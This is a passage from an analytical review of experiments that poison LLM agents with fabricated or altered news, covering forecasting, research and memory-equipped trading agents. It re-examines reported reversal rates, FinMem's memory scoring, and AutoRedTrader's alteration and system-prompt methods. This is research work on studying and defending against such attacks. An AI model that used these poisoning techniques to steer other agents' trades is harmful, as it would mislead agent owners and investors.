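On stock questions, multiplying exposure by the reversal rate under forced exposure does not give the correct reversal rate with the system's own searches for any of the three systems. It would if a false article reversed forecasts only when the system read it. As before, reversal rates cover only forecasts that initially opposed the article.

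| System | Found by own search | Reversed under forced exposure | Product | Reversed with own search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single hybrid search | 17% | 80% | 14% | 33% |
| AIA Forecaster | 88% | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| Grok system | 90% | 93% | 84% | 41% |

The single search reversed more forecasts than the product predicts because about 20 percent of forecasts reverse by chance when the search misses the article. Including those reversals gives 0.17 × 0.80 + 0.83 × 0.20, or 30 percent, close to the measured 33 percent. Chance did not inflate the result in the web experiment by Zhang and colleagues, because they counted reports that mentioned an invented name, and no report did so unless the added text had reached the agent.

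The other two systems fell well below the product, even though chance reversals should have pushed them above it too. This is probably because "exposed" means different things in the two tests. Under forced exposure, every agent saw the article at the top of its first search results. With the systems' own searches, a run counted as exposed if at least one agent found the article, at any rank. If each of ten agents independently had a 19 percent chance of finding it, 88 percent of runs would count as exposed, but on average only about two of the ten agents would have read it. The other eight would reduce the article's effect on the average forecast.

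More than two agents probably read the article, because their searches overlap. In one example, the Grok system first predicted that Disney shares would rise by 1.4 percent, with seven of its eight runs pointing up. After a fabricated report of a $2.5 billion fine entered the archive, it predicted a 2.4 percent fall, with seven of eight pointing down. Most of those runs presumably found the report.

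On prediction-market questions, the product is much closer to the measured reversal rate for the two larger systems. Each cell gives the product first and then the measured rate.

| System | Sports | Politics | Economic releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single hybrid search | 12%, 16% | 29%, 31% | 23%, 30% |
| AIA Forecaster | 27%, 22% | 62%, 63% | 55%, 46% |
| Grok system | 28%, 26% | 75%, 74% | 57%, 57% |

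Agents have few ways to search for one match or one vote, so if one agent finds the article, most of the others probably do too. When asked about a share price, one agent can search for earnings, another for competitors and a third for interest rates. This would explain why the product fails mainly on stocks.

The single search and the AIA Forecaster both reversed 33 percent of stock forecasts, but the article probably accounts for more of the AIA Forecaster's reversals. It added about 10 percentage points for the single search (0.17 × 0.60). The AIA Forecaster's rate of chance reversals is probably close to the 9 percent that Zhang and Stadie measured for the system that takes the median of eight runs, in which case the article added about 24 points.

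### What the models did with the article

Under forced exposure, the false article changed fewer decisions in the AIA Forecaster than in a single-search system, mainly because it was one of about 22 passages each agent read instead of one of five. It changed 60 percent of decisions in the single-search system, 39 percent for an individual AIA agent and 34 percent for the final forecast, so averaging the ten agents' forecasts added little protection.

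The extra reading hardly helped Grok 4.20, which reversed 97 percent of opposing forecasts after a single search, 96 percent inside the AIA Forecaster and 93 percent inside the Grok system. The Grok system reversed only 60 percent with the other three models, so its 93 percent in the earlier table reflects the model more than the system's design.

In Zhang and Stadie's control described earlier, a genuine article in the same position changed about a third as many stock decisions as the fabricated one. It moved the typical forecast by 0.2 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for the fabricated one. On prediction-market questions, the genuine article changed 17 percent of decisions and the fabricated one changed 52 percent. These gaps, too, may partly reflect the genuine articles' lower relevance.

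A model might follow a false article because it cannot tell it from a genuine one. Zhang and Stadie showed 975 passages one at a time to Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6, GLM-5.3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked whether each was fabricated. The models flagged 98 percent of the fabricated articles, but they also flagged 46 percent of the genuine passages, from 20 percent for GLM-5.3 Flash to 68 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. If one in five passages were fabricated, only about 35 percent of the flagged passages would be false. In a real archive, where fabrications are much rarer, almost all the flagged passages would be genuine.

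Zhang and Stadie conclude that the models cannot verify the news, but another of their results suggests a narrower conclusion. When told that exactly one of five passages was fabricated, the models identified it in 94 percent of cases, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing. They can evidently tell which passage looks most suspicious, perhaps from its style, but not how suspicious a passage must look before they should reject it. An agent reading the morning's news isn't told how many of its passages are false.

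The models rarely raised doubts unprompted, although their instructions warned that the evidence might be unreliable. The fabricated event was the stated reason for 95 percent of single-search forecasts, and only 6 percent of the explanations questioned whether it had happened. The AIA supervisor did better under forced exposure, noting in 29 percent of runs that the event rested on one report or was missing from other coverage. But it was seldom confident enough to overrule the agents. When the system ran its own searches, the supervisor overruled them in 15 of 180 runs, and in 11 of those it moved the forecast towards the article.

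Finding conflicting reports through a wide search may not make an agent more cautious. Zhang and Stadie tested this on 41 stock questions by placing two fabricated articles with opposite implications in the context. The share of forecasts too small to act on was 68 percent without the articles and 31 percent with both, about the same as with one. Of the explanations, 83 percent mentioned the conflict, but none of the 614 hedged on the direction. Zhang and Stadie had instructed the models never to refuse a numerical answer, which may have discouraged hedging, though the models could still have given a forecast near zero.

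### Why average accuracy can hide the damage

An owner who monitors an agent's accuracy might not notice any of this. Under forced exposure, the single-search systems predicted the right direction on 52 percent of stock questions, compared with 48 percent without the fabricated articles, a difference within the range of chance. Splitting the questions by whether the article's direction turned out right shows a large change:

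| Article's direction | Questions | Accuracy without article | Accuracy with article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 87 | 50% | 15% |
| Right | 96 | 46% | 86% |

The two changes cancel because the directions given in the articles were right about half the time. The agent's accuracy had come to depend largely on the publisher's, so a customer who followed the agent would have been betting in the directions the publisher chose.

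This cancellation depends on short-term stock moves being about equally likely to go up or down. If a publisher usually argues for the less likely outcome, average accuracy should fall noticeably. Because most of Lu and Zhang's questions resolved to "no", five false articles supporting "yes" worsened their standard forecaster's Brier score from 0.250 to 0.451.

Forced exposure also had less effect on longer-term forecasts. For the ForecastBench shares, it reversed 72 percent of the single-search systems' seven-day forecasts and 54 percent of their 30-day forecasts. Agents that trade on short-term news are therefore more vulnerable than those that invest for a month or more.

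### Planted documents and research agents

Unlike a system that searches only once, an agent that searches repeatedly can in principle check a suspicious claim. Several experiments have tested whether agents do so. Two used the corpus of *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), which contains about 100,000 documents collected for difficult research questions so that researchers can test the search system and the language model separately.

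Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well* tested agents built on two open models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, on 641 of these questions, using BM25 for retrieval. When the experimenters inserted a false document into the search results, the agents gave its answer about 80 percent of the time, whether it appeared in the first search or the fifth. When the gpt-oss-120B agent had to find the document itself, it gave the false answer to 22.9 percent of questions, and its accuracy fell from 21.9 to 9.0 percent. With three false documents per question that were more general and each supported one fact, the false answer rate was 18.5 percent.

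Dividing 22.9 by 80 suggests that the agent found the specific document for about 29 percent of questions. The estimate is rough because the false answers were mistakes that other models had made on the same questions, and the agent might have made some of them anyway. The agent also answered most questions wrongly without any planted document, so a false answer often did not replace a correct one.

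After encountering a false document, the agents searched less and reported more confidence. *DRNOISE* (2026) examined this change in detail, using newer models that could usually find the right answer. In each of its 100 tasks, the agent could work out the answer only by combining several records, such as a supplier's safety certificates and delivery times. The experimenters then added one ordinary-looking summary that directly stated a wrong answer.

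| Model | Correct without the summary | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.4's searches found the false summary in all 100 tasks, which is unsurprising because no other document stated an answer directly. They also found at least one of the true records every time. But the false summary reduced the agent's exposure to the evidence against it. The average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5, and the share of tasks in which the agent collected a complete set of records fell from 45 to 16 percent.

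Telling GPT-5.4 to verify what it retrieved raised its score only from 12 to 28 correct answers out of 100. Instructions that distinguished summaries from underlying records raised it to 67, but they were written for this kind of false document. The agent also answered correctly more often when the claim appeared in an anonymous forum post instead of a trade-publication review, even though it found the post almost as often as the review.

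Publishing more false documents may add little once an agent has read one. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested DeerFlow, WebThinker and Gemini Deep Research with 5,933 misleading documents. A document's search rank and the number of documents beyond the first had little influence on whether the final report adopted the false conclusion. But the forecasts in Lu and Zhang's study moved more when false articles ranked higher and when there were more of them. A research agent that opens many results over a long session may depend less on their order than a forecaster that summarizes one list of articles.

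*DRNOISE* also tested GPT-5.4 without search by giving it all the original records at once. The model answered every task correctly, and still answered 91 correctly when the false summary was included. It could usually resolve the conflict when it had all the evidence, but when it had to search for itself, it often stopped before finding all of it.

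## Trading agents with memory: exposure and decisions measured together

The agents described so far start each question with no memory of earlier ones. An agent that trades every day usually keeps a memory, which works as a second corpus with its own ranking rule.

*FinMem* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of the best-known trading agents with memory. *INVESTORBENCH* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) reused that agent's memory to compare 13 language models at trading shares, cryptocurrencies and exchange-traded funds. Liu and colleagues then tested the InvestorBench agent with AutoRedTrader, their method for altering Bitcoin news, and measured both how much false news the agent retrieved and how often its trades changed.

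### How FinMem ranks its memories

FinMem has a language model summarise each document and stores the summary in one of three memory layers. Daily news goes into the shallow layer, quarterly company reports into the intermediate layer and annual reports into the deep layer. On each trading day, the agent retrieves the five highest-scoring memories from each layer, reads them together with recent price movements, and chooses whether to buy, sell or hold. The main tests used GPT-4-Turbo, which has long been superseded.

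A memory's score is the sum of three parts:

score = recency + relevance + importance

- Recency is exp(−d / Q), where d is the memory's age in days. It starts at 1 and falls faster the smaller Q is.
- Relevance is the cosine similarity between the embedding of the memory and the embedding of the agent's query. The query contains the trading question and a description of the agent's character.
- Importance is v × α^d. The starting value v is 40, 60 or 80, and α sets how much of it remains after each day.

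The constants depend on the layer:

| Layer | Q | α | Chance of starting at 40, 60 or 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 14 | 0.9 | 80%, 15%, 5% |
| Intermediate | 90 | 0.967 | 5%, 80%, 15% |
| Deep | 365 | 0.988 | 5%, 15%, 80% |

If a part exceeds 1, FinMem scales it to between 0 and 1 before adding it. Yu and colleagues do not give the scaling rule, so the example below divides importance by 100.

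Suppose the shallow layer holds a genuine report from ten days ago that Orvane's largest customer has renewed its contract. This morning, the layer also receives the false report that Orvane has lost this customer. The genuine report is slightly more relevant to the query and drew a higher starting importance.

| Part of the score | Genuine report, ten days old | False report, this morning |
|---|---|---|
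| Recency | exp(−10/14) = 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Relevance | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Importance | 60 × 0.9^10 / 100 = 0.21 | 40 / 100 = 0.40 |
| Total | 1.55 | 2.20 |

Age alone decides this comparison, because the genuine report would score only 1.77 even with the highest starting importance and a perfect relevance of 1. FinMem penalises age twice, through recency and through the decay of importance. This suits daily news, most of which is stale after ten days, but the old report of the renewed contract is the agent's best evidence against the false report.

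The false report competes mainly with other news items from the same morning, which have the same recency. Importance can't separate true from false here either, because FinMem draws its starting value at random, using the probabilities in the table, which depend on the layer and not on the publisher or the content. The false report and any one genuine item draw the same value about two-thirds of the time, and relevance then determines which ranks higher. Otherwise their importance differs by at least 0.2, which is more than most differences in relevance between two articles about the same company.

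The layers give a stock-trading agent some protection, because a false news item can displace other news but not a summary of the annual report. If all five news memories were false, they would be only five of the 15 memories that the agent reads, a misinformation exposure rate of 33 percent. This protection depends on the other layers containing memories, and the Bitcoin data in InvestorBench consists of only prices and news, since there are no quarterly or annual reports for Bitcoin.

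### How a false memory could gain importance

FinMem deletes a memory when its recency falls below 0.05 or its importance, before scaling, falls below 5. With the constants above, importance always falls below its threshold first. A news item lasts 20 days if its initial importance is 40 and 27 days if it is 80, both less than the 30 days Yu and colleagues state.

FinMem keeps some memories longer because it has used them. When it makes a decision, it lists the memories that most influenced that decision. A memory that it identifies as pivotal for investment success gains 5 points of importance. Memories that qualify for promotion move to a deeper layer, where they decay more slowly, and their recency score resets to 1.

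These rules could favour a false report that happened to lead to a profitable trade. Suppose the agent sells Orvane because of the report, and the share price falls the next day because the whole market does. The report may gain 5 points for prompting a profitable trade, since the rule doesn't require it to be true. Over short periods, prices rise and fall about equally often, so a false report that calls for a trade has roughly an even chance of looking right the next day.

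The formulas show how much such credit would be worth. Take a false report that started at 40 and is now ten days old:

- Its importance has fallen to 40 × 0.9^10, or about 13.9. Without any credit, FinMem deletes it on day 20.
- With one credit of 5 points, it has 18.9 and lasts until day 23, if the added points decay like the rest.
- With one credit and a promotion to the intermediate layer, it lasts until about day 50, if its importance carries over.

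If the report were credited every day, its importance would never run out. Each day's score would be 0.9 times the previous one plus 5, which settles at 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50, more than most news items start with. Once promoted to the intermediate layer, the report would also compete with summaries of quarterly filings instead of each morning's news. There are few of these summaries, so the report might take one of the five places every day.

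The agent's own notes could outlast the report. FinMem regularly writes a reflection on its recent trades, with the returns and the reasons for them, and stores it in the deep layer. A reflection that starts with an importance score of 80, as most in that layer do, lasts 230 days. If one of the reasons was the false report, removing the report from the news archive would not remove the reflection.

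FinMem's training period makes this more likely. Before trading, the agent goes through several months of past news, is told whether the price rose or fell the next day, and works out which memories explain the move. If a false report from those months matched the direction of the price move, it would look like a good explanation, and the agent would carry it into live trading as experience.

All of this is an inference from the scoring rules. In their tests on Tesla shares, Yu and colleagues varied the language model, the agent's attitude to risk and the number of memories it retrieves. They did not switch off the reinforcement or plant false news. Li and colleagues describe the same 5-point credit but do not test it either. A direct test would be to plant the same false reports in two copies of the agent, one with reinforcement and one without, and count how often each recalls them after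 a profitable trade and after a losing one.

The result might be smaller than the formulas suggest, because the agent also credits genuine memories. If it credits most of what it reads, the false report gains no advantage over them.

### The AutoRedTrader experiment

Liu and colleagues tested the agent on 60 days of Bitcoin trading, from 1 March to 29 April 2023. They ran it once on genuine news and again with altered articles added to the pool every day, then compared the runs by misinformation exposure rate (MER) and decision change rate.

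AutoRedTrader makes eight types of small changes to genuine articles. An altered article may give a different cause for the same event, reverse the direction of the news, shift its tone, change its figures, use figures from another period, replace one measure with a related one (such as net income for revenue) or name a related company. The eighth type covers any other small changes.

Two automatic evaluators then check each altered article. One measures how similar it is to the original, and the other measures how likely a detector is to flag it as misinformation. In their description of the method, Liu and colleagues require an article to pass both checks. In their algorithm, however, an article that fails either check is rewritten in an academic or news-agency style and then only has to pass the detection check. Some altered articles in the pool may therefore be less similar to their originals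 than the description implies.

The method also learns from the agent. After each round, it receives the agent's return and a record of which types of change preceded a different decision. A type that has done so h times gets a weight of

w = 1 + a × h

where a is a constant, and the method picks each type with a probability proportional to its weight. This resembles FinMem's own reinforcement, and it has the same weakness. If the agent changes its mind by chance, the type of alteration in its context that day still gets the credit.

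A further component leaves the news unchanged and adds text to the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions that its owner writes. The added text is meant to induce one of five habits known from research on investors: overconfidence, fear of losses, anchoring on a first number, following the crowd, or seeking confirmation. Someone who can only publish articles cannot change this prompt or see the agent's returns or decisions. Yu and colleagues' tests show that such text can greatly affect returns. Trading Tesla shares in the second half of 2022, FinMem returned −19 percent when its character description made it seek risk and +55 percent when the description made it adapt its attitude to recent results.

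For comparison, Liu and colleagues adapted three existing methods to write misleading versions of the same news. LIFE generates fake news, Pliny is a collection of prompts for bypassing a model's safety training, and AutoRedTeamer is a general-purpose system for finding prompts that make models misbehave.

| Method | MER | Decision change rate | Days changed, of 60 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
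| Genuine news only | – | – | – | +23.50% |
| LIFE | 73.00% | 15.00% | 9 | +39.86% |
| Pliny | 35.00% | 16.67% | 10 | +52.73% |
| AutoRedTeamer | 43.67% | 21.67% | 13 | +44.18% |
| AutoRedTrader | 69.00% | 26.67% | 16 | +22.27% |

The days in the fourth column follow from the percentages. The exposure rates are all multiples of 1/300, which would fit an agent that retrieves five items a day for 60 days. If so, 207 of the 300 items retrieved in the AutoRedTrader run were false, as were 219 of the 300 in the LIFE run.

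### What the exposure rates show

In the abstract, introduction and conclusion, Liu and colleagues credit AutoRedTrader with the strongest results on both measures. But LIFE has the highest exposure in their table, as they concede when they discuss it. LIFE's lead is 12 items in 300, small enough to be chance. The gap between these two methods and Pliny, at 105 items, is far too large to be chance.

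Liu and colleagues do not report what share of the pool is false. If half of it is, the chance baseline is 50 percent, and AutoRedTrader and LIFE are moderately above it, while Pliny and AutoRedTeamer are below it. The true baseline for AutoRedTrader is probably lower, because its checks reject some altered copies. If they rejected a fifth of the copies, the baseline would be 44 percent.

The table also appears to show that exposure alone does little. LIFE had the highest exposure and changed the fewest decisions, so Liu and colleagues conclude that false news must also be relevant to the decision. The types of alteration AutoRedTrader uses suggest a more specific reason, because only the reversal is designed to change whether the news favors buying or selling. When the method changes a figure, for instance, it does not turn a rise into a fall. An agent that wants to buy because revenue rose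 4 percent will probably still buy if the altered article reports 9 percent, so many of the false items may give it no reason to change its trade. Breaking the results down by type of alteration would test this, but Liu and colleagues do not do so.

The agent saw false news often enough to rule out rare exposure as an explanation for how few decisions changed. At five items a day, the 207 false items must have been spread over at least 42 days. The decision therefore changed on at most 38 percent of the days with false news (16 of 42), even if every change fell on one of those days. When Zhang and Stadie put a single fabricated article among five passages, it changed 64 percent of stock decisions. The assets, models and measures differ, but the comparison fits the idea that several subtle alterations can influence a decision less than one invented event.

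Wang and Saxena contrast AutoRedTrader's 26.67 percent with the higher rates for their own fabricated posts. Their agent does not search, but retrieval explains only part of the gap, because the Bitcoin agent's rate is at most 38 percent even on exposed days.

### Whether the decision changes differ from chance

The difference between 16 and 9 changed days looks large in percentages. If the days are independent, its standard error is

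√(0.267 × 0.733 / 60 + 0.150 × 0.850 / 60) = 0.073

or 7.3 percentage points. The difference of 11.7 points is about 1.6 standard errors, which falls short of the usual threshold of about 2. AutoRedTrader's lead over AutoRedTeamer is three days.

This calculation ignores that both methods ran on the same 60 days against the same clean run. A sharper comparison would require knowing which days changed under each method, but Liu and colleagues give only the totals. If all nine of LIFE's days were among AutoRedTrader's 16, the other seven would have changed only under AutoRedTrader, and chance would produce a 7-to-0 split in either direction about 1.6 percent of the time. If the two sets of days did not overlap, chance would produce a split of 16 to 9 or wider about 23 percent of the time.

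The days are not independent either, because the agent carries memories from one day to the next. A false item from 10 March can influence decisions for weeks, so one successful alteration might account for several of the 16 days. Liu and colleagues inject false news every day, which makes it impossible to separate the effect of what the agent read that morning from the effect of what it remembered. Injecting false news on a single day and following the agent for the next month would show how long the effect lasts.

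A more serious problem is that Liu and colleagues report only one clean run, with no rerun as a control. They also don't name the language model or its temperature. Li and colleagues ran the same kind of agent at a temperature of 0.6, and Yu and colleagues used 0.7. At those temperatures, a second run on the same genuine news would differ from the first on some days.

Li and colleagues found that some agents' decisions varied between repeated trials even when no false news was involved. In one example, most of the news in the agents' memory about Tesla on 5 March 2021 was positive or neutral, while the share price was falling sharply. Agents built on GPT-4 and o1-preview consistently decided to sell, but those built on Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-67B took different actions in repeated trials. *TrustTrade* (2026) also treats instability as a common fault of such agents and proposes combining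 several agents' views to reduce it.

If the Bitcoin agent changed its decisions between clean runs as often as Zhang and Stadie's stock forecasts reversed (17 percent), a clean rerun would differ on about ten days. That is as many as in the Pliny run and more than in the LIFE run, so neither method would have a visible effect, and AutoRedTrader's effect beyond chance would be about six days. The 17 percent figure is not an estimate for this agent, but it raises the possibility that most of the changes in every run were due to chance. That would be a second explanation for why LIFE's high exposure came with few changed decisions.

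Wang and Saxena handle this better. They record the clean decision at temperature 0, where they describe their agent as deterministic, and then run each attack ten times at temperature 0.1. The attack runs are still slightly random, but much less so than at 0.6 or 0.7.

### Which parts of the method matter

Liu and colleagues also removed the components of AutoRedTrader one at a time:

| Component removed | MER | Decision change rate | Days changed | Return |
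|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.00% | 26.67% | 16 | +22.27% |
| Similarity and detection checks | 63.00% | 18.33% | 11 | +34.61% |
| Feedback from the agent | 64.00% | 21.67% | 13 | +40.13% |
| Text in the system prompt | 63.33% | 23.33% | 14 | +39.36% |
| Small factual changes | 58.33% | 21.67% | 13 | +38.21% |
| Rewriting | 66.00% | 18.33% | 11 | +21.64% |

Removing the small factual changes lowered exposure the most, by almost 11 percentage points. Removing the rewriting barely lowered exposure but reduced the number of changed days from 16 to 11. Liu and colleagues infer that the factual changes make the false news easier to retrieve and that the rewriting makes it more persuasive once the agent has read it.

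The first inference is surprising, because changing one figure in an article rarely affects its rank. The lower exposure could instead come from rewriting, since every altered article in this variant had been fully rewritten, which changes far more of the wording than a small edit does. The result without rewriting does not support this explanation, because exposure fell slightly instead of rising, though a difference of nine items in 300 could be due to chance.

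The same variant also raises the question of how much the false content influenced decisions. Without the factual changes, the method relies only on rewriting, and the rewriting step is told to keep every fact. If it did, the "false" articles in this variant were true ones in different words, yet the agent's decisions still changed on 13 days. The false content would then account for only three of AutoRedTrader's 16 days, and rewording, the text in the system prompt and chance would account for the rest. This variant is the closest thing to a placebo in the experiment, though the rewriting may have introduced errors of its own.

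The variant without the text in the system prompt is the most relevant to a publisher who can only post articles. With it, the decision changed on 14 days, one more than with AutoRedTeamer. But this variant still used feedback from the agent, and Liu and colleagues did not test one with neither the system-prompt text nor the feedback.

Exposure fell from 69 to 63 percent without the system-prompt text, so the text also seems to have affected retrieval, although it changes no article directly. One possible explanation is that FinMem's relevance score uses a query that includes the agent's character, so an agent told to fear losses may retrieve more news about losses. Another is that AutoRedTrader uses the chosen habit when it alters an article, so removing the habit changes the articles too.

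The number of changed days differs by two to five out of 60 between any two of these variants. Liu and colleagues report a fall to 11 days with a safeguard based on past prices, but that difference is of the same size and just as uncertain.

### Why the returns went up

With three of the four methods, the agent earned a higher return than in the clean run, which used genuine news. It earned 52.73 percent with Pliny's articles, compared with 23.50 percent in the clean run. Only AutoRedTrader lowered the return, by 1.23 percentage points. Liu and colleagues call this supporting evidence of harm, but they note that returns are very sensitive to single trades.

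The way Yu and colleagues calculate returns shows how sensitive. They add up each day's price change multiplied by the agent's position:

return = Σ ln(p(t+1) / p(t)) × action(t)

Here p(t) is the closing price on day t. If buying counts as 1, holding as 0 and selling as −1, an agent that sells rather than buys before a 3 percent fall gains 3 percent instead of losing it, a difference of about 6 points. If Liu and colleagues use the same formula, a handful of lucky changes could explain the whole 29-point gain in the Pliny run, where the agent's action changed on ten days.

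None of the methods tried to push the agent into losing trades. A change in any direction counted as a success, so roughly half the changes should have helped the agent and half hurt it. Such an attack would often leave the return unchanged or higher, so a return like that does not show that the agent is safe. An attacker who chose the direction could do much more damage with the same number of changed decisions, for example by making the agent buy something the attacker wanted to sell.

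The returns also vary widely for reasons unrelated to false news. In Li and colleagues' Bitcoin test, which ran from April to November 2023, changing the language model alone produced returns ranging from −20.8 percent (Palmyra-Fin-70B) to +34.1 percent (o1-preview). Buying and holding earned 21.8 percent. Liu and colleagues give no buy-and-hold return for their own 60-day test, so it is unclear whether the clean agent's 23.50 percent return reflects any skill that false news could have impaired. Their simulation also leaves out trading costs, which would reduce returns under any method that makes the agent trade more often.

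## What makes a retrieved falsehood change a trade

Once an agent has read a false text, its next trade depends on what the text claims, how it is worded and what the agent already planned to do. Wang and Saxena tested all three factors on a trading agent. They put every false item straight into the agent's context, so their results measure how the items influenced trades but not whether the agent would have retrieved them.

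### False information compared with instructions

The main tests used the GPT-4o-mini agent described earlier, which was told to follow price trends. For each of 15 US stocks, the agent made a decision based on ordinary news, then made it again after one short false item was added. A decision counted as changed if the action or the number of shares was different.

The main comparison tested 25 items of false information and 20 items that gave the model instructions, ten times each on every stock. This took 3,750 runs for the false information and 3,000 for the instructions. A test of 22 invented events added 990 runs, and smaller tests brought the total to about 10,000.

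In a control, the agent ran ten times per stock with nothing added, and none of the 150 decisions changed. Chance therefore explains very few of the changes seen in the attacks. But an agent this consistent will also give nearly the same answer in all ten runs of an attack, so the 3,750 runs are closer to 375 independent observations, one for each pair of item and stock, all from a single trading day.

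On average, false information changed 62 percent of decisions and instructions changed 14 percent. The rate for false information depended on its kind:

| Kind of false information | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| A specific invented event | 79% |
| Invented technical indicators | 65% |
| Several invented sources that agree | 62% |
| A one-sided selection of evidence | 53% |
| A claim about the market's mood | 51% |

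Wang and Saxena's explanation is that the agent's owner told it to act on news, whereas following a planted instruction would mean abandoning that task. But their set-up may have widened the gap. They labelled each item as adversarial, and a model trained to resist planted instructions may dismiss a labelled instruction more readily than a labelled news report. In a quarter of the instruction runs, the planted text also called for misusing tools that this agent does not have. Without those runs, instructions changed 16 percent of decisions. The two groups also overlap, because the published example of one-sided evidence includes an instruction to consider nothing else.

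For one model, the label made a large difference. Wang and Saxena gave four models the 12 event items that had worked best on the main agent, once under the label and once as an ordinary headline at the top of the feed:

| Model | Changed, labelled | Changed, unlabelled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

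Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have looked immune in a test that used only labelled items. The unlabelled item also came first in the feed instead of last, so its position may explain part of the difference. All four models now have successors.

### The event

The 22 invented events fall into seven categories:

| Category | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Regulation and law | 67% |
| Management, insiders and short sellers | 64% |
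| Takeovers, buybacks and similar | 58% |
| Options and market structure | 54% |
| Economic data | 49% |
| Earnings and analysts | 46% |
| Market mood | 26% |

A falsehood's category only roughly predicts how often it changes a decision. Within regulation and law, a rumour about export controls changed 87 percent of decisions, while a report of an investigation by the US markets regulator changed 29 percent. That gap is wider than the one between the highest and lowest categories.

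Invented good news changed more decisions than invented bad news. Reports of earnings above expectations changed 71 percent of decisions, and reports of earnings below expectations changed 22 percent. Wang and Saxena point out that for most stocks the agent held no shares and planned no trade. It could therefore buy in response to good news, but had no shares to sell in response to bad news.

When an invented event did change the decision, the new action was the intended one in 474 of 543 cases, or 87 percent. In most of the other cases, bad news made the agent cancel a purchase, which also suits a publisher who wants the price to fall. When a claim about market mood changed the decision, the new action was the intended one only 52 percent of the time, so a vague claim can change what the agent does but doesn't reliably produce the intended trade.

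An invented event also seems to have more influence than a small change to a genuine article. Zhang and Stadie changed one fact in each of 46 genuine articles and placed them in the context of Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 and GLM-5.3 Flash. The altered articles reversed 32 percent of opposing stock forecasts, while fabricated articles reversed 74 percent. About 17 percent reverse by chance. When the system ran its own searches, it found the altered articles in 26 percent of runs and the fabricated ones in 17 percent. That difference could be due to chance, but it fits the expectation that an altered article keeps the ranking of its original.

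### The company and the planned action

Wang and Saxena's agent usually ignored news about companies other than the one it was trading. When they showed it false items about Apple, Tesla or Amazon while it was deciding on a different stock, only 7 percent of its decisions changed. Most of those were decisions about Nvidia, 32 percent of which changed. An agent trading Orvane might therefore ignore a hoax about an airline but react to one about another chip maker.

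Wang and Saxena acknowledge that they did not test whether adding any block of text would change decisions. The items about other companies serve as a partial placebo, and this extra text alone had little effect.

The rate also varied between stocks, from 34 percent for Microsoft to 87 percent for Amazon. The agent's planned action may explain part of this variation. False information changed 68 percent of decisions on the ten stocks the agent planned to hold and 48 percent on the five it planned to buy. Each stock had only one planned action that day, so the test cannot separate the effect of the plan from the effects of other differences between the companies.

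The planned action mattered most for fake indicators, which changed 91 percent of decisions to hold but only 12 percent of decisions to buy. Wang and Saxena infer that fake indicators cannot override a purchase that the real ones support. A simpler explanation is that the fake indicators were favourable, so an agent about to buy had no reason to change its decision. A measure that counts only changed decisions would miss cases where the agent relied on a fake indicator but still did what it had planned.

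The same problem affects the results for agents that already owned the stock. None of their decisions changed, compared with 58 percent for agents without shares, but the owners were about to sell anyway. Wang and Saxena accept that the lack of change does not show that these agents resisted the false text.

The owner's settings also affected how often the agent changed its decisions. On five stocks, it changed 70 percent of them when told to trade aggressively and 28 percent when told to be conservative. The conservative setting cut the rate to zero on stocks the agent had planned to hold, but the rate stayed at 70 percent on the two it had planned to buy.

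### Larger models

Wang and Saxena also tested larger models with five of their strongest items, on five stocks. GPT-4o changed 44 percent of its decisions and GPT-5 changed 45 percent, compared with 65 percent for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o ignored the invented indicators, which contradicted the real ones in its context, but followed the invented events 93 percent of the time. GPT-5 followed the invented events 43 percent of the time and the invented indicators 60 percent of the time.

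The GPT-5 figure comes from 75 runs. Some of the changes may be due to chance, because GPT-5's temperature cannot be lowered and the control, in which no decisions changed, covered only the main agent.

Newer models are not clearly safer. In Zhang and Stadie's forced-exposure test, a fabricated article led Claude Sonnet 5 to reverse 75 percent of the stock forecasts that contradicted the article, and GPT-5.6 to reverse 87 percent.

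### Other news in the context

A false item can change an agent's decision even when the agent reads it among many others. Wang and Saxena tested this by adding between 12 and 240 headlines to the feeds for Apple, Google and Nvidia. The false item still changed the decision in all 60 runs.

However, they used only 12 different headlines, all about the general economy, and repeated them, so the longest feed contained each one 20 times. None of the headlines contradicted the false claim. Wang and Saxena say that genuine reports contradicting it would be a stronger test.

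Zhang and Stadie tested how a model's forecasts change when it reads opposing articles. With one fabricated article in the context, 86 percent of forecasts followed its direction. Adding a genuine article made almost no difference (87 percent), but adding a fabricated article that argued the opposite reduced the share to 44 percent. Which of the two opposing articles the model followed depended mostly on their content, and placing an article first increased its share by only about 9 percentage points. Contradiction therefore seems to matter far more than the number of articles. A real denial might have less effect than the opposing article, which addressed the exact question.

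Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, mixed true and false passages on general-knowledge questions. Without any passages, GPT-4o answered 74 of 100 questions correctly. With three passages in its context, it failed on some of those 74:

| False passages among the three | Questions failed, of 74 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 28 |
| 1 | 31 |
| 2 | 34 |
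| 3 | 42 |

A single false passage among three probably turned many hesitant answers into confident wrong ones, even though it seems to do little harm here. Yigit-Sert rated how assertive each failed answer was, from 0 to 2. With three false passages, the average rating was 1.61 points higher than with none. Since the scale ends at 2, the average with none was at most 0.39, so most of those answers must have been hesitant. With one false passage, the average was at least 1.17.

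The genuine passages came from an automatic search and may not always have contained the right answer, so they did not necessarily contradict the false one. Llama-3.1-8B, the other model in the test, also failed more often when false passages were present.

### Credibility cues

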